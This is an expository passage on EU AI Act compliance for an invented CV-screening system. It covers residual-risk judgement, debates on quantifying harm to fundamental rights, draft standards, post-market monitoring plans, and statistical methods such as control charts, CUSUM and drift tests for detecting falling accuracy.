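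Article 9(5) requires the provider to judge the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk. Without the overall judgement, a provider could divide wrong rejections into ten causes, accept 2% for each, and end up accepting 20% in total.

### Events that force an early review

Article 9 calls for "regular systematic review and updating" but sets no interval and lists no events that would require an earlier review. A practical rule is to reopen an entry whenever one of its fields is no longer true.

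Crossing the alarm threshold calls the risk assessment into question most directly, because the estimated probability is then probably wrong. A new version of the system, or of another company's model on which it runs, may change the causes of harm. A new country or occupation changes who can suffer harm. If an employer starts using the system to select apprentices, some applicants may be under 18, and Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to affect them adversely. If an audit finds that few employers sample their rejected CVs, most employers are not carrying out one of the listed measures.

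Growth in applicant numbers is easy to overlook because it does not change the percentages. If the number of qualified applicants doubled to 20,000 a month, an error rate of 8% would mean 1,600 wrong rejections, well above the 1,000 the managing director had in mind when she approved the limit. Technical progress can also make an entry out of date. Recital 65 ties the choice of measures to the state of the art, so once competitors can keep wrong rejections at 4%, the company has to explain why it still accepts 10%.

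A serious complaint should also prompt a review, even if all the figures look normal, because the complaint may concern a harm that nobody entered in the register.

### The dispute over quantifying harm to rights

Product safety engineers have long judged residual risk. ISO 14971, the international standard for risk management of medical devices, requires the manufacturer to set criteria for acceptable risk, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, reduce the risks and then evaluate what remains. Many manufacturers rank probability and severity, for instance from 1 to 5, and place each risk in a matrix whose cells they have marked in advance as acceptable or unacceptable. Some multiply the two ranks. A manufacturer may still accept a residual risk that fails the criteria if it cannot practicably reduce the risk further and the medical benefits outweigh it.

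Mathematically, this approach calculates expected risk. The provider multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. In the example, suppose that 40 of the 800 wrong rejections occur because the system marks applicants down for maternity leave. The company gives each of these rejections a severity of 10 and each ordinary error a severity of 1. The monthly total is then 760 × 1 + 40 × 10 = 1,160. Now suppose an update prevents 450 ordinary errors but doubles the maternity-leave rejections to 80. The new total is 310 × 1 + 80 × 10 = 1,110, so the update counts as an improvement even though it doubles the number of women who suffer discrimination.

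Gasiola and colleagues cite several legal scholars who object to this kind of exchange in principle, because measuring the value of a fundamental right may be contradictory. Two of them, Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, see rights as moral limits on what public and private bodies may do. If they are right, the update's benefit to 450 people cannot justify the 40 additional violations. The comparison with medicine also fails because a patient accepts the risk of an implant for her own health, whereas in recruitment the applicant bears the risk and the employer saves time.

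Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, makes two further objections. The first is that some AI technologies create deep uncertainties, in which nobody can calculate the probability or the effect of a bad outcome. This objection is weak for the main entry in the register, because wrong rejections happen hundreds of times a month and the company can estimate their number. It is stronger for slower harms, such as qualified people who give up applying for a type of work. The second is that defining a risk always involves a value judgement about whose interests matter, and that marginalised groups tend to lose out. The severity score of 10, for example, did not come from a measurement, and with a score of 12 the same update would have counted as a change for the worse.

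The main reply is that courts already measure interference with rights. They assess how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate, and they sometimes award compensation for it. Gasiola and colleagues cite an EU court's award of €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully sent to a third country. They accept that money is not a natural measure for freedom of expression or democracy, and they note that the Commission declined to value effects on fundamental rights in money in its own impact assessment for the Act. They propose an ordinal scale, which ranks interferences from slight to very serious without measuring how much worse one is than another.

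An ordinal scale avoids assigning a monetary value to rights, but multiplying its scores by probabilities gives numbers without a clear meaning, because a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. Gasiola and colleagues combine a weighing of costs and benefits with what they call a severity-first approach, in which the assessor considers severity before probability. They see this order in the Act, which bans some practices because of how gravely they affect people, even where the probability of harm may be low. They hold that no purpose can outweigh the harm when a system affects the recognised core of a right.

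This reply answers the critics' strongest point by dropping the idea that enough small benefits can outweigh a grave violation. It doesn't settle who decides which violations are grave. The paper itself concludes that leaving the choice of method to providers invites risk hacking.

### What the draft standard proposes

prEN 18228 builds on product safety practice but makes several changes for fundamental rights. It keeps the definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity, and it borrows its definition of the risk management file from ISO 14971. Yet a note specifies that severity need not be a number. The draft counts any interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no material loss or never learns of it. It also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit under any circumstances, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to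 limit under certain conditions. People who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood can count as a vulnerable group, and the draft mentions job loss as a temporary cause of vulnerability. On that definition, many of the people who send CVs to the 40 employers are vulnerable.

The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The table of contents in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists separate processes for setting criteria for individual and overall residual risk, and an annex on criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. The draft defines acceptable risk by the current values of society, but each provider will have to decide what those values imply for its product. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, similarly concluded that neither the Act nor the AI standards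 are likely to settle the legal and political questions that the Act's requirements raise.

The standard is still a draft. Drafting finished in December 2025, according to ETUC, and the formal enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, began on 7 May 2026. Finland's standards body, SFS (2026), set a 9 July deadline for comments. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) dates the public consultation in Germany from 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date, eight months before the first providers of Annex III systems need the standard.

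That date could slip. The draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, failed its enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, although CEN and CENELEC still adopted it less than six months later. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure under which an AI standard that passes its enquiry may skip the final vote. The drawback is that the drafters then deal with the comments only in the next version.

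Once the Commission publishes its reference, prEN 18228 should have a clearer legal effect than EN 18286, because the presumption of conformity undoubtedly covers Article 9 but may not cover Article 17. But a provider could follow the prescribed process and still choose a limit that an authority considers too high.

### How the method changes the example's limit

Under a pure expected-risk approach, the company sets one limit of 10% for all wrong rejections. The system's rate of 8% is below that limit, and the 40 cases caused by maternity leave account for only 0.4 percentage points of it, so the company could release the system and deal with those cases later.

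Under a severity-first approach, the company splits the entry into ordinary errors and marking someone down for maternity leave. Nobody has a right to be shortlisted, so an ordinary error is at most a mild interference with the freedom to seek work, and a limit of 10% may be defensible. Marking someone down for maternity leave is sex discrimination under EU law, and no rate of it is acceptable. The company must remove the known cause before release. Similar faults could still appear, so it can set the alarm threshold at one confirmed case.

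Weighing the extra work for employers against the benefit to applicants could lower the limit for ordinary errors as well. The longer shortlist would give each employer 25 more CVs to read a month. At three minutes each, that is 50 hours of work across the 40 employers to spare 200 people from wrong rejection, or 15 minutes per person. If the company can reduce wrong rejections to 6% with so little work, it will have trouble defending a limit of 10%, and the same margins would suggest a limit of 8% with an alarm at 7%. If only one in 20 of the added CVs comes from a qualified applicant, the same work spares 50 people at an hour each, and the company has a stronger case for keeping the shortlist as it is. Recruiters can check this by reading a sample of CVs from just below the cut-off. In this invented example, they have done so and found one in 20, so the company keeps its limit of 10% for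 ordinary errors and adds a separate entry for discrimination.

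## Planning what evidence to collect from systems in use

The CV-screening company has set an alarm at 9% wrong rejections. Its software records every rejection, but only a person who reads the CV or meets the applicant can judge whether the rejection was wrong. The company therefore has to decide before release how to obtain these judgements and which faster signals to watch in the meantime.

### What Article 72 requires

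The European Commission's online text of Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The duty continues after sales end. If the company stopped selling the product in 2030 but three employers kept using it, the company would still have to collect data on how the product performed for them.

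Evidence of continuing compliance must cover human oversight, cybersecurity and clear information for deployers as well as accuracy, because the requirements include all of these. If recruiters have stopped opening rejected CVs, the company has reason to doubt that its oversight features work, even if the error rate is still 8%. The effort must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, so the company can spend most of its budget on collecting evidence of wrong rejections and discrimination.

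To analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, the provider has to know which ones are in use. The company could ask employers to declare every AI tool in their application process and tag the applications that pass through one. If applications from an employer's chatbot score lower than those that applicants typed themselves, the company has reason to investigate. It cannot tag CVs that applicants wrote with their own AI assistants, so it has to look for changes in the wording of CVs over time.

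### The plan, before the template exists

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The provider draws up that documentation before marketing the system, so the plan must exist before the first sale. An authority can later compare the plan with the records.

Article 72 does not list the plan's contents. The original Act required the Commission to prescribe a template by February 2026. The Digital Omnibus replaced this requirement with the guidance due by 2 September 2027, which is to include a template.

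Until then, a provider can work from the questions that Punzi and colleagues derived from the Act's annex on technical documentation. The questions cover how the plan detects drift, falling performance and emerging risks, how the provider uses feedback from deployers, users and incident reports, and how the results reach the risk management system and trigger corrective action. Clause 9 of EN 18286 covers the surrounding procedures. A medical device manufacturer can add the missing elements to the monitoring plan that device law already requires, if the level of protection is equivalent. Banks have the same option for systems such as credit scoring.

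### Automatic logs

Logs give the fastest warning. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's post-market monitoring, and let deployers monitor the system's operation. The article prescribes minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, so providers of other high-risk systems must work out what to record.

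For each application, the invented company might log the time, the employer, the software version, the cut-off, the score and whether the software could read the file. If one employer introduces an unusual form and scores there fall sharply, the company can see the drop within a day. The log does not show whether the low-scoring applicants were qualified. It is also biased towards faults that the designers expected, because they chose what to record.

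Two unfinished standards address that choice: ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard provides the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the Act. According to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 calls for logging during routine operation, automated checks and human interventions. It covers details such as error messages, failed operations and recovery steps, but sets no fixed format. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, still listed both standards as under development in July.

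The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, requires providers to keep reassessing which events to log. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, so a month in which nobody at an employer opens a rejected CV is an event worth recording.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. For irreversible harm, the draft standard also requires retention until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. For example, a wrong rejection is irreversible once the employer has filled the job, and an applicant who suspects discrimination may take more than six months to find a lawyer.

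### Reports from employers, applicants and recruiters

The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires deployers to monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the provider. Because the provider writes those instructions, it has more influence over the monitoring than it may realise. An instruction to "monitor the results regularly" gives an employer very little guidance. The provider could instead ask the employer to read 20 randomly chosen rejected CVs a month and return a form saying how many of those applicants deserved an interview.

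On average, 2% of rejected applicants are qualified (800 of 40,000). An employer reading 20 rejected applicants' CVs a month would therefore find one qualified applicant every two or three months, and might reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. Together, the 40 employers would find about 16 a month, enough for the company to start looking for common causes.

Reports outside this routine take weeks or months to arrive, and they tend to be about faults that inconvenience employers, such as unqualified people on a shortlist. The law sets a faster route for urgent cases. A deployer with reason to think that the system presents a risk, even when used as instructed, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, before anyone else.

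Applicants can complain only if they know that software assessed them. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or assists decisions about them. But complaints typically come weeks after the decision, and only from people who suspect an error and are confident enough to write. One workshop participant expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys and only unhappy ones to answer, as quoted in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

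The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of the error rate, but their content can reveal a cause that is missing from the risk register. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting individual reports, combining them to evaluate a system, and acting on the results. The company can do this on a small scale by labelling each complaint with the employer, occupation and suspected cause. It may then find, for example, that four nurses who complained about four different employers all have the same foreign diploma.

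Recruiters also produce evidence when they override the system, for example by moving a rejected applicant to the shortlist. The company can see overrides within days, but a low override rate may mean either that the system is accurate or that recruiters accept whatever it proposes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient for this reason. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. If the company also records whether the recruiter opened the CV before accepting the result, it can roughly distinguish agreement from inattention.

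### Re-reviewing cases and repeating tests

Of these sources, only random re-review directly estimates the company's main measure. Each month, experienced recruiters read a random sample of applications and judge them without seeing the scores. The sample must include some shortlisted applications, or the reviewers will know that the system rejected everything they read.

Suppose the sample contains 2,000 rejected and 500 shortlisted CVs. At three minutes each, reading them takes 125 hours a month. The reviewers should find about 40 qualified people in the rejected sample, which implies about 800 among all the rejected CVs. If the true rate is 8%, an estimate from one month's sample would fall roughly between 6% and 10%, so the company has to combine several months of samples to tell 8% from 9%. A large fault would show up in four to six weeks.

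Even a low error rate among the reviewers can distort the estimate. If they wrongly approve just 1% of the 1,960 unqualified people in the rejected sample, they add about 20 names to the 40 correct ones. The company would then estimate 1,200 wrong rejections instead of 800, or 11.5% of qualified applicants, and would wrongly conclude that it had exceeded its 10% limit. A second reviewer should therefore check every rejected CV that the first one approves, which means about 60 CVs, or three more hours of work. Reviewers may also share the system's biases, in which case they will confirm its errors.

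Extra sampling of CVs just below the cut-off, where 5% of applicants are qualified instead of 2%, is useful only as an addition to the random sample. Sampling only those CVs would save time, but a system that misreads foreign diplomas may give applicants who hold them scores far below the cut-off, and the sample would miss them.

A fixed test can show whether the system has changed. The company keeps 2,000 CVs that an expert panel has judged and runs them through the live system every week and before every release. If a software update or a change in the underlying language model alters the scores, the company can see it within a week. The test cannot detect changes in the applicants, because the test CVs stay the same. Developers may also tune the system to the test, even unintentionally, so the company should keep the CVs away from them and replace some each year.

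### Published incidents

A provider can learn about faults it has not yet seen from other companies' failures. The public AI Incident Database accepts submissions, and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, collects AI-related headlines from around the world. Incidents often appear in these sources months or years late, because someone must first discover the fault and then publicise it. A participant in the NIST workshops pointed out that coverage is also biased towards newsworthy cases. For example, a chatbot that insults a celebrity will make headlines sooner than a screening tool that undervalues part-time work. Published incidents can therefore help a provider add entries to its risk register, but they are nearly useless for estimating probabilities.

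### When the employer holds the data

Most of this evidence comes from the employers. Article 72 allows for data that deployers provide, but neither it nor Article 26 gives the provider a general right to obtain deployers' records. Rao and colleagues found the same problem throughout the AI supply chain, where developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Their sources add that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that confidentiality promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents. An employer may reasonably fear that a report about unfair rejections will be used as evidence against it.

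The provider has most bargaining power before the sale, so the contract should settle access. In the invented company's case, each employer could agree to:

- return the monthly form and pass on complaints within five working days;
- allow the company to re-review a random sample of applications;
- announce new application forms, new uses and connected AI tools in advance;
- keep its logs for an agreed period and retrieve a randomly chosen record once a year.

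The retrieval exercise is worth doing. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that mid-sized companies often have a retention policy but no proof that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone can find the logs. In return, the company can promise to use the data only for monitoring and to send each employer its own results. It also needs a contract that requires its language-model supplier to give notice before changing the model.

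Good design reduces employers' work. If the company hosts the software, it can store logs centrally and draw the random sample automatically. If an employer runs the software on its own computers, the software can calculate totals there and send only those. A recruiter who overrides a result can choose a reason from a short list in seconds.

Pooling the data is also difficult because the 40 employers may use different cut-offs, forms and connected tools. Ferrario (2026) argues in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that the Act gives no auditable test for whether two versions or configurations in use at the same time count as the same system. A provider that relies on evidence from one customer to reassure another implicitly assumes that both use the same system. The company should record each employer's settings and check whether error rates differ between them before it combines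 the figures.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Even full access to employers' files would not show how rejected applicants would have performed at work. Employers learn this only about the people they hire, often after several months of probation. Those hires do not represent all applicants, because the system and then the recruiters selected them. Even if all of them did excellent work, the rate of wrong rejections could still be 8% or 30%.

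The problem is milder in medicine, because a hospital can in principle follow up a patient whom its software classified as healthy, whereas an employer cannot assess work that never took place. But even in medicine, confirmed outcomes are often late, expensive or unavailable, so Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* for tests that need few of them.

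The company could interview some rejected applicants at random, but if 2% of them are qualified, it would need about 50 interviews to find one who is. Re-review makes interviews practical because the company can send the roughly 40 people its reviewers find each month back to the employers. The interviews then test the reviewers' judgement, and some of the 40 may be hired. The reviewers have to finish within days, while the vacancies are still open.

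### Limits from data protection and police secrecy

An employer normally decides why it collects applicants' data, and the software company processes the data on its behalf. To use the same data for its own monitoring, the company needs a legal basis and must collect no more than that purpose requires. Article 72 supports the company's case for using the data but does not settle which data are necessary. The company can replace names with codes and leave the key with the employer, then delete sampled CVs once the reviewers have finished. Recruiters have privacy rights too, so the company should report overrides for each employer rather than each recruiter. Stricter rules apply to data on ethnicity or health, which some bias tests need.

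The duties to collect data under Article 72 and to inform the provider under Article 26 explicitly exclude the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. The provider of a face recognition system may therefore never learn which matches led officers to the wrong person. Article 12 requires the most detailed logs for these systems, including the input data behind each match and the people who verified it, but the police hold these logs. The provider can still run fixed tests and ask for data that are not operationally sensitive, such as software errors. Authorities that use such systems to search for suspects in recorded footage must also report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities, which may as a result know more about the system's use than the provider does.

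### How well-tested the methods are

Few organisations have shown that their monitoring works. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 evaluated it only offline or under controlled conditions, and nine tested it in live use. For generative AI, the evidence was largely industry material and vendors' claims.

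The review also found that most monitoring focuses on the step where a model turns an input into an output, and that no source covered an entire system. In CV screening, a fault may begin earlier, when the software misreads a file, or later, when a recruiter misunderstands a score. Tools have automated much of the detection, but people still do most of the configuring, investigating and responding, so a provider that buys a monitoring tool still needs staff to interpret its warnings.

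Rao and colleagues at NIST reached compatible conclusions after holding three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts, as well as federal agencies, and reviewing 87 papers. Participants lacked trusted guidelines, agreed performance baselines and clear procedures for responding to an anomaly. Problems in how people use AI systems took up a larger share of the workshops than of the literature, which suggests that practitioners encounter difficulties that researchers have neglected. The study records expert opinion, mainly about generative AI, and does not measure how common each gap is.

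Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. They describe existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

Given this record, the invented company should test its plan as well as its product. It could take a copy of the system, introduce a fault that makes it ignore foreign diplomas, run last month's applications through it and see whether the planned checks detect the fault. If the random sample contains too few affected applicants to reveal it, the company needs a larger sample or a separate one for people who trained abroad.

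### A one-page plan for the CV-screening system

The plan below is invented, like the company.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Every version in use at the 40 employers, with its settings and connected AI tools |
| Main questions | How many qualified applicants does the system reject, overall and at each employer? Does it discriminate? Do recruiters check its results? Do employers use it for other purposes? |
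| Logs | Scores, versions, settings, unreadable files and recruiters' actions; automatic check every day |
| Random re-review | 2,000 rejected and 500 shortlisted CVs a month, judged without scores; second reviewer for rejected CVs judged qualified |
| Fixed test | 2,000 CVs, every week and before each release |
| Employers' reports | Form on 20 rejected CVs each month; suspected serious incidents immediately |
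| Complaints and overrides | Coded by employer, occupation and cause; reviewed every week |
| Published incidents | Search every month; new types of fault go into the risk register |
| Later outcomes | Interview results for applicants returned to employers; probation results once a year |
| Alarm thresholds | 9% wrong rejections overall; a separate threshold for each employer; one confirmed case of discrimination |
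| Data protection | Names replaced by codes; sampled CVs deleted after review; log retention agreed with each employer, at least six months |
| Responsibility | The monitoring lead reports every month to the risk manager, who updates the register |
| Known gaps | Work performance of rejected applicants; applicants' private use of AI assistants; small faults at single employers |
| Review of the plan | Every quarter, after any fault that the plan missed, and when the Commission publishes its template |

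## Detecting faults and falling accuracy

Under its monitoring plan, the CV-screening company collects logs every day and has a sample of CVs re-reviewed every month. The results of both vary by chance, even when the system works as it did before release. If reviewers estimate that the system wrongly rejected 9.4% of qualified applicants in March, after 8% in February, the monitoring lead has to decide whether the system has become worse or the increase is due to chance. Factory engineers have worked on this problem since the 1920s, and statisticians have adapted their methods to machine learning. The right method depends on what may have changed.

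### Three kinds of change

A sudden fault is usually technical. For example, an employer's recruitment software might start exporting CVs without dates of employment. The applicants' scores would drop overnight even though the applicants were the same as before. The remedy would be to repair the export.

Inputs can also change because different people apply. Every June, for instance, many school leavers send in their first CVs. Statisticians write X for the inputs and Y for the correct output, here whether the applicant is qualified. They call it covariate shift when P(X), the mix of CVs, changes but P(Y|X), the probability that an applicant with a given CV is qualified, stays the same. This may do no harm, since a system that judges school leavers well can judge more of them equally well.

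In concept drift, P(Y|X) changes. Suppose a country begins to recognise a foreign nursing diploma. Applicants with that diploma who were unqualified last month are now qualified, although their CVs have not changed. Checking the inputs cannot reveal this, so someone has to judge recent cases. Different kinds of drift can also occur together, as when applicants start writing with AI assistants.

### Control charts and the size of the sample

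A control chart plots a measure over time and marks a limit that chance alone would rarely cross. For a proportion p in a sample of n cases, the upper limit is usually

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true rate. The factor of three is used because about 99.7% of sample proportions fall within three standard errors of the true value, according to an open textbook from eCampusOntario. Half of the rest lie above the upper limit, so a stable process crosses it in about 0.135% of samples.

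This chart suits large, abrupt faults. The company receives about 1,667 applications a day. Suppose its software normally cannot read 2% of the files. The limit is then 3%. If every file from one average employer becomes unreadable, the overall share of unreadable files rises to about 4.5%, and the company finds out the same day.

Wrong rejections are harder to detect because the company learns about them only through re-review. Suppose reviewers find 1,000 qualified applicants in a random sample each month and check how many of them the system rejected. At a true rate of 8%, the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/1,000), or 0.86 percentage points, and the limit is 8 + 3 × 0.86 = 10.6%. If the true rate rises to 11%, the standard error becomes 0.99 points, and the limit is 0.43 standard errors below the new rate. Assuming a normal distribution, each month's result then has about a two-thirds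 chance of exceeding the limit, so detection takes 1.5 months on average.

With 100 qualified applicants a month, the standard error is 2.7 points and the limit is about 16%. A true rate of 11% is 1.64 standard errors below the limit, so the chance of detecting it is 5% each month, and detection takes 20 months on average.

One applicant in five is qualified, so these samples require 5,000 and 500 reviews. The reviews are more careful than those assumed in the monitoring plan and take five minutes each instead of three, or about 417 and 42 hours a month. The larger sample takes ten times as many hours, but a rise from 8% to 11% means 300 more wrong rejections every month, which is 6,000 people over 20 months and 450 over 1.5 months.

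These figures are approximate because they assume that the 8% is known exactly, that the reviewers make no mistakes and that each month is independent of the last. They also use the smooth normal curve in place of the binomial distribution, which allows only whole numbers of people. An exact binomial calculation gives 22 months instead of 20 for the small sample, and a false alarm rate somewhat above 0.135%.

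The company's actual plan lies in between. Its 2,000 rejected and 500 shortlisted CVs give about the same precision as 550 qualified applicants drawn at random, so the limit is about 11.5%, and a rise to 11% takes nearly three months to detect.

None of these limits is close to the 9% alarm threshold in the risk register. If the company compared each month's estimate with 9%, chance alone would set off the alarm in one month in eight with the largest sample, and more often with the smaller ones. To use a threshold so close to the normal rate, the company has to combine evidence from several months.

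### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart does this by keeping a running total:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k), with an alarm when Cₜ > h

Here Xₜ is the number of errors found in month t. The reference value k lies between the number expected in normal operation and the number expected after a harmful rise. The total therefore shrinks in a normal month, but it never falls below zero, so a run of good months does not delay the detection of a later rise. After a rise, the total grows month by month until it passes h.

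For counts of errors, Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives the value of k that suits a rise from p₀ to p₁ in samples of n:

k = n × ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)) / ln((p₁/(1 − p₁))/(p₀/(1 − p₀)))

For 1,000 qualified applicants and a rise from 8% to 9%, this gives 84.9, about halfway between 80 and 90. Suppose the company uses 85 and sets h at 17. If the reviewers find 78, 91, 88, 93 and 90 wrong rejections in five successive months, the running total is 0, 6, 9, 17 and 22, and the alarm goes off in the fifth month, when the total first exceeds 17. The highest monthly count, 93, is well below the control chart's limit of 106.

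The table compares the average delays of the two charts when each gives a false alarm about once every 740 months. The CUSUM figures come from an approximation in Bourazas's slides, with k set about half a standard error above the normal count.

| Qualified applicants reviewed a month | True rate rises from 8% to | Control chart | CUSUM chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 1.5 months | 2 months |
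| 1,000 | 9% | 24 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 11% | 20 months | 8 months |
| 100 | 9% | 13 years | nearly 5 years |

The same pattern appears in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on factory monitoring. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, a control chart needed 44 measurements on average and a CUSUM chart about 10. For a shift of three standard deviations, the control chart was slightly faster. According to the chapter, engineers often run both together, and the company should do the same.

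One false alarm in 740 months, or 62 years, is a stricter standard than necessary for a single measure. With the setting from the five-month example, the CUSUM chart gives a false alarm about every 50 months and detects a rise to 9% after an average of four months instead of eight. Loosening the control chart in the same way shortens its delay even more. With a limit of 9.8%, it would have the same rate of false alarms and take five months. With the smaller sample in the monitoring plan, the CUSUM chart takes about six months. The company expected two months' warning between its 9% alarm and its 10% limit, but this assumed it would know the true rate. The sampling delay could use up all of that time, which is a reason to pay for more reviews or to lower the alarm threshold.

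### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Input checks are much cheaper, since nobody has to judge a CV. The company can compare this week's applications with those on which it tested the system. The population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used in credit scoring, divides a feature into bands and computes

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the share of cases in band i at the time of the test and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 50% of CVs used to be short, 30% medium and 20% long, and the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The index is (−0.2) × ln(0.6) + 0 + 0.2 × ln(2) = 0.24. A common convention treats anything above 0.2 as a major change.

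That convention fails for small samples. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift by drawing each day's batch from the same census data, which covered about 30,000 people and 14 features. With 50 people a day, the PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days. With 100 it did so on 29 days, with 150 on 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. This happens because, even without drift, the index averages roughly the number of bands minus one, divided by the sample size. For ten bands and 50 people, that is already 0.18.

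An average employer in the example sends about 42 applications a day, which is too few for a useful daily PSI. The company can compute the PSI weekly for each employer, on about 290 applications, or daily for all employers together.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better in Singh's small batches. When Singh gradually raised the ages in the data by up to 20 years, this test gave an alarm on as many as 90% of the days with drift. Maximum mean discrepancy, which compares all features at once, missed nearly all of these shifts at its default settings. A detector that raises few false alarms may be insensitive, which is another reason to try the monitoring plan on an artificial fault.

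Measuring how much new inputs differ from old ones is suited to detecting broken data feeds and changes in who applies. It does not show whether the system still judges applicants correctly.

### Estimating accuracy without new judgements

Several methods are meant to close that gap by estimating current accuracy from inputs alone. The simplest reweights old results. Suppose foreign-trained people were 5% of qualified applicants in the pre-release test, and the system wrongly rejected 30% of them and 6.8% of everyone else, which gives the overall 8%. If their share rises to 20%, the company can calculate a new wrongful rejection rate of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 6.8, or about 11.5%, without reading any CVs.

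The calculation assumes covariate shift, which means that the system still makes errors at the same rate within each group. It also estimates each group's new share of qualified applicants from its share of all applicants, because nobody knows who is qualified without re-review. The old test must also include enough cases of every kind that now appears. If it contained no applicants from a certain country, weighting cannot make up for their absence.

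Other methods assume label shift, in which the share of qualified people changes but qualified people's CVs look the same as before. This assumption might hold for a few months after a large local employer closes. A third approach averages the system's confidence scores to estimate its accuracy, assuming that predictions made with 90% confidence are still right nine times out of ten.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, object that the assumptions of covariate or label shift are often unrealistic and that nobody can verify them without correct answers for new cases. In medicine, an epidemic changes how many people have a disease, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither assumption holds. The objection is sound, but the estimates are still useful. An estimate of 11.5% is a good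 reason to re-review more foreign-trained applicants this month, but an estimate of 8% does not justify reviewing fewer, because it would also be 8% if a diploma had just gained recognition and the system was rejecting everyone who held it.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the company follows five measures for each of its 40 employers, 200 in all, and checks them every day against a one-sided limit of three standard errors. Even if nothing goes wrong, it should expect 200 × 30 × 0.00135 = 8.1 false alarms a month. If each takes half a day to investigate, someone spends about four working days a month on false alarms. The greater harm comes later, when that person stops checking alarms carefully and misses a real fault.

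The average of eight holds even if the measures are related, but the alarms then come in clusters. A public holiday might set off 20 in one morning. The average does change if a measure's value on one day is correlated with its value the day before. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM chart designed for one false alarm in 200 observations. If successive values have a correlation of 0.5, false alarms come every 38 observations. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the preceding ones and chart the prediction errors.

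A Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm among all the checks. Allowing an average of one false alarm a month from 6,000 checks gives each check a 1 in 6,000 chance of a false alarm, which raises the limit from 3 to about 3.6 standard errors. A stricter limit also makes real faults harder to detect. If the company applied the same limit to its monthly sample of 1,000 qualified applicants, the chance of detecting a rise to 11% would fall from 67% to 47% a month.

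Singh likewise reports that the correction reduced both false alarms and sensitivity. The loss of sensitivity is what theory predicts, but Singh's detailed results give weak support for the drop in false alarms, because they list exactly the same number with and without the correction.

The company can set limits on its 200 technical measures that only a large change would cross, since a real fault there is usually large. It can keep a more sensitive limit for wrong rejections, which harm applicants and are checked only once a month.

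### A test that remains valid under constant checking

Testing repeatedly as data accumulates causes a related problem. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm keeps that rate only if it is run once, at a sample size fixed in advance. If the monitoring lead repeats it whenever new reviews come in and stops at the first alarming result, her chance of a false alarm rises above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with a bound meant to fail 10% of the time. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

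Their own test allows checking after every case. It compares two hypotheses:

H₀: R(new) ≤ R(test) + ε, against H₁: R(new) > R(test) + ε

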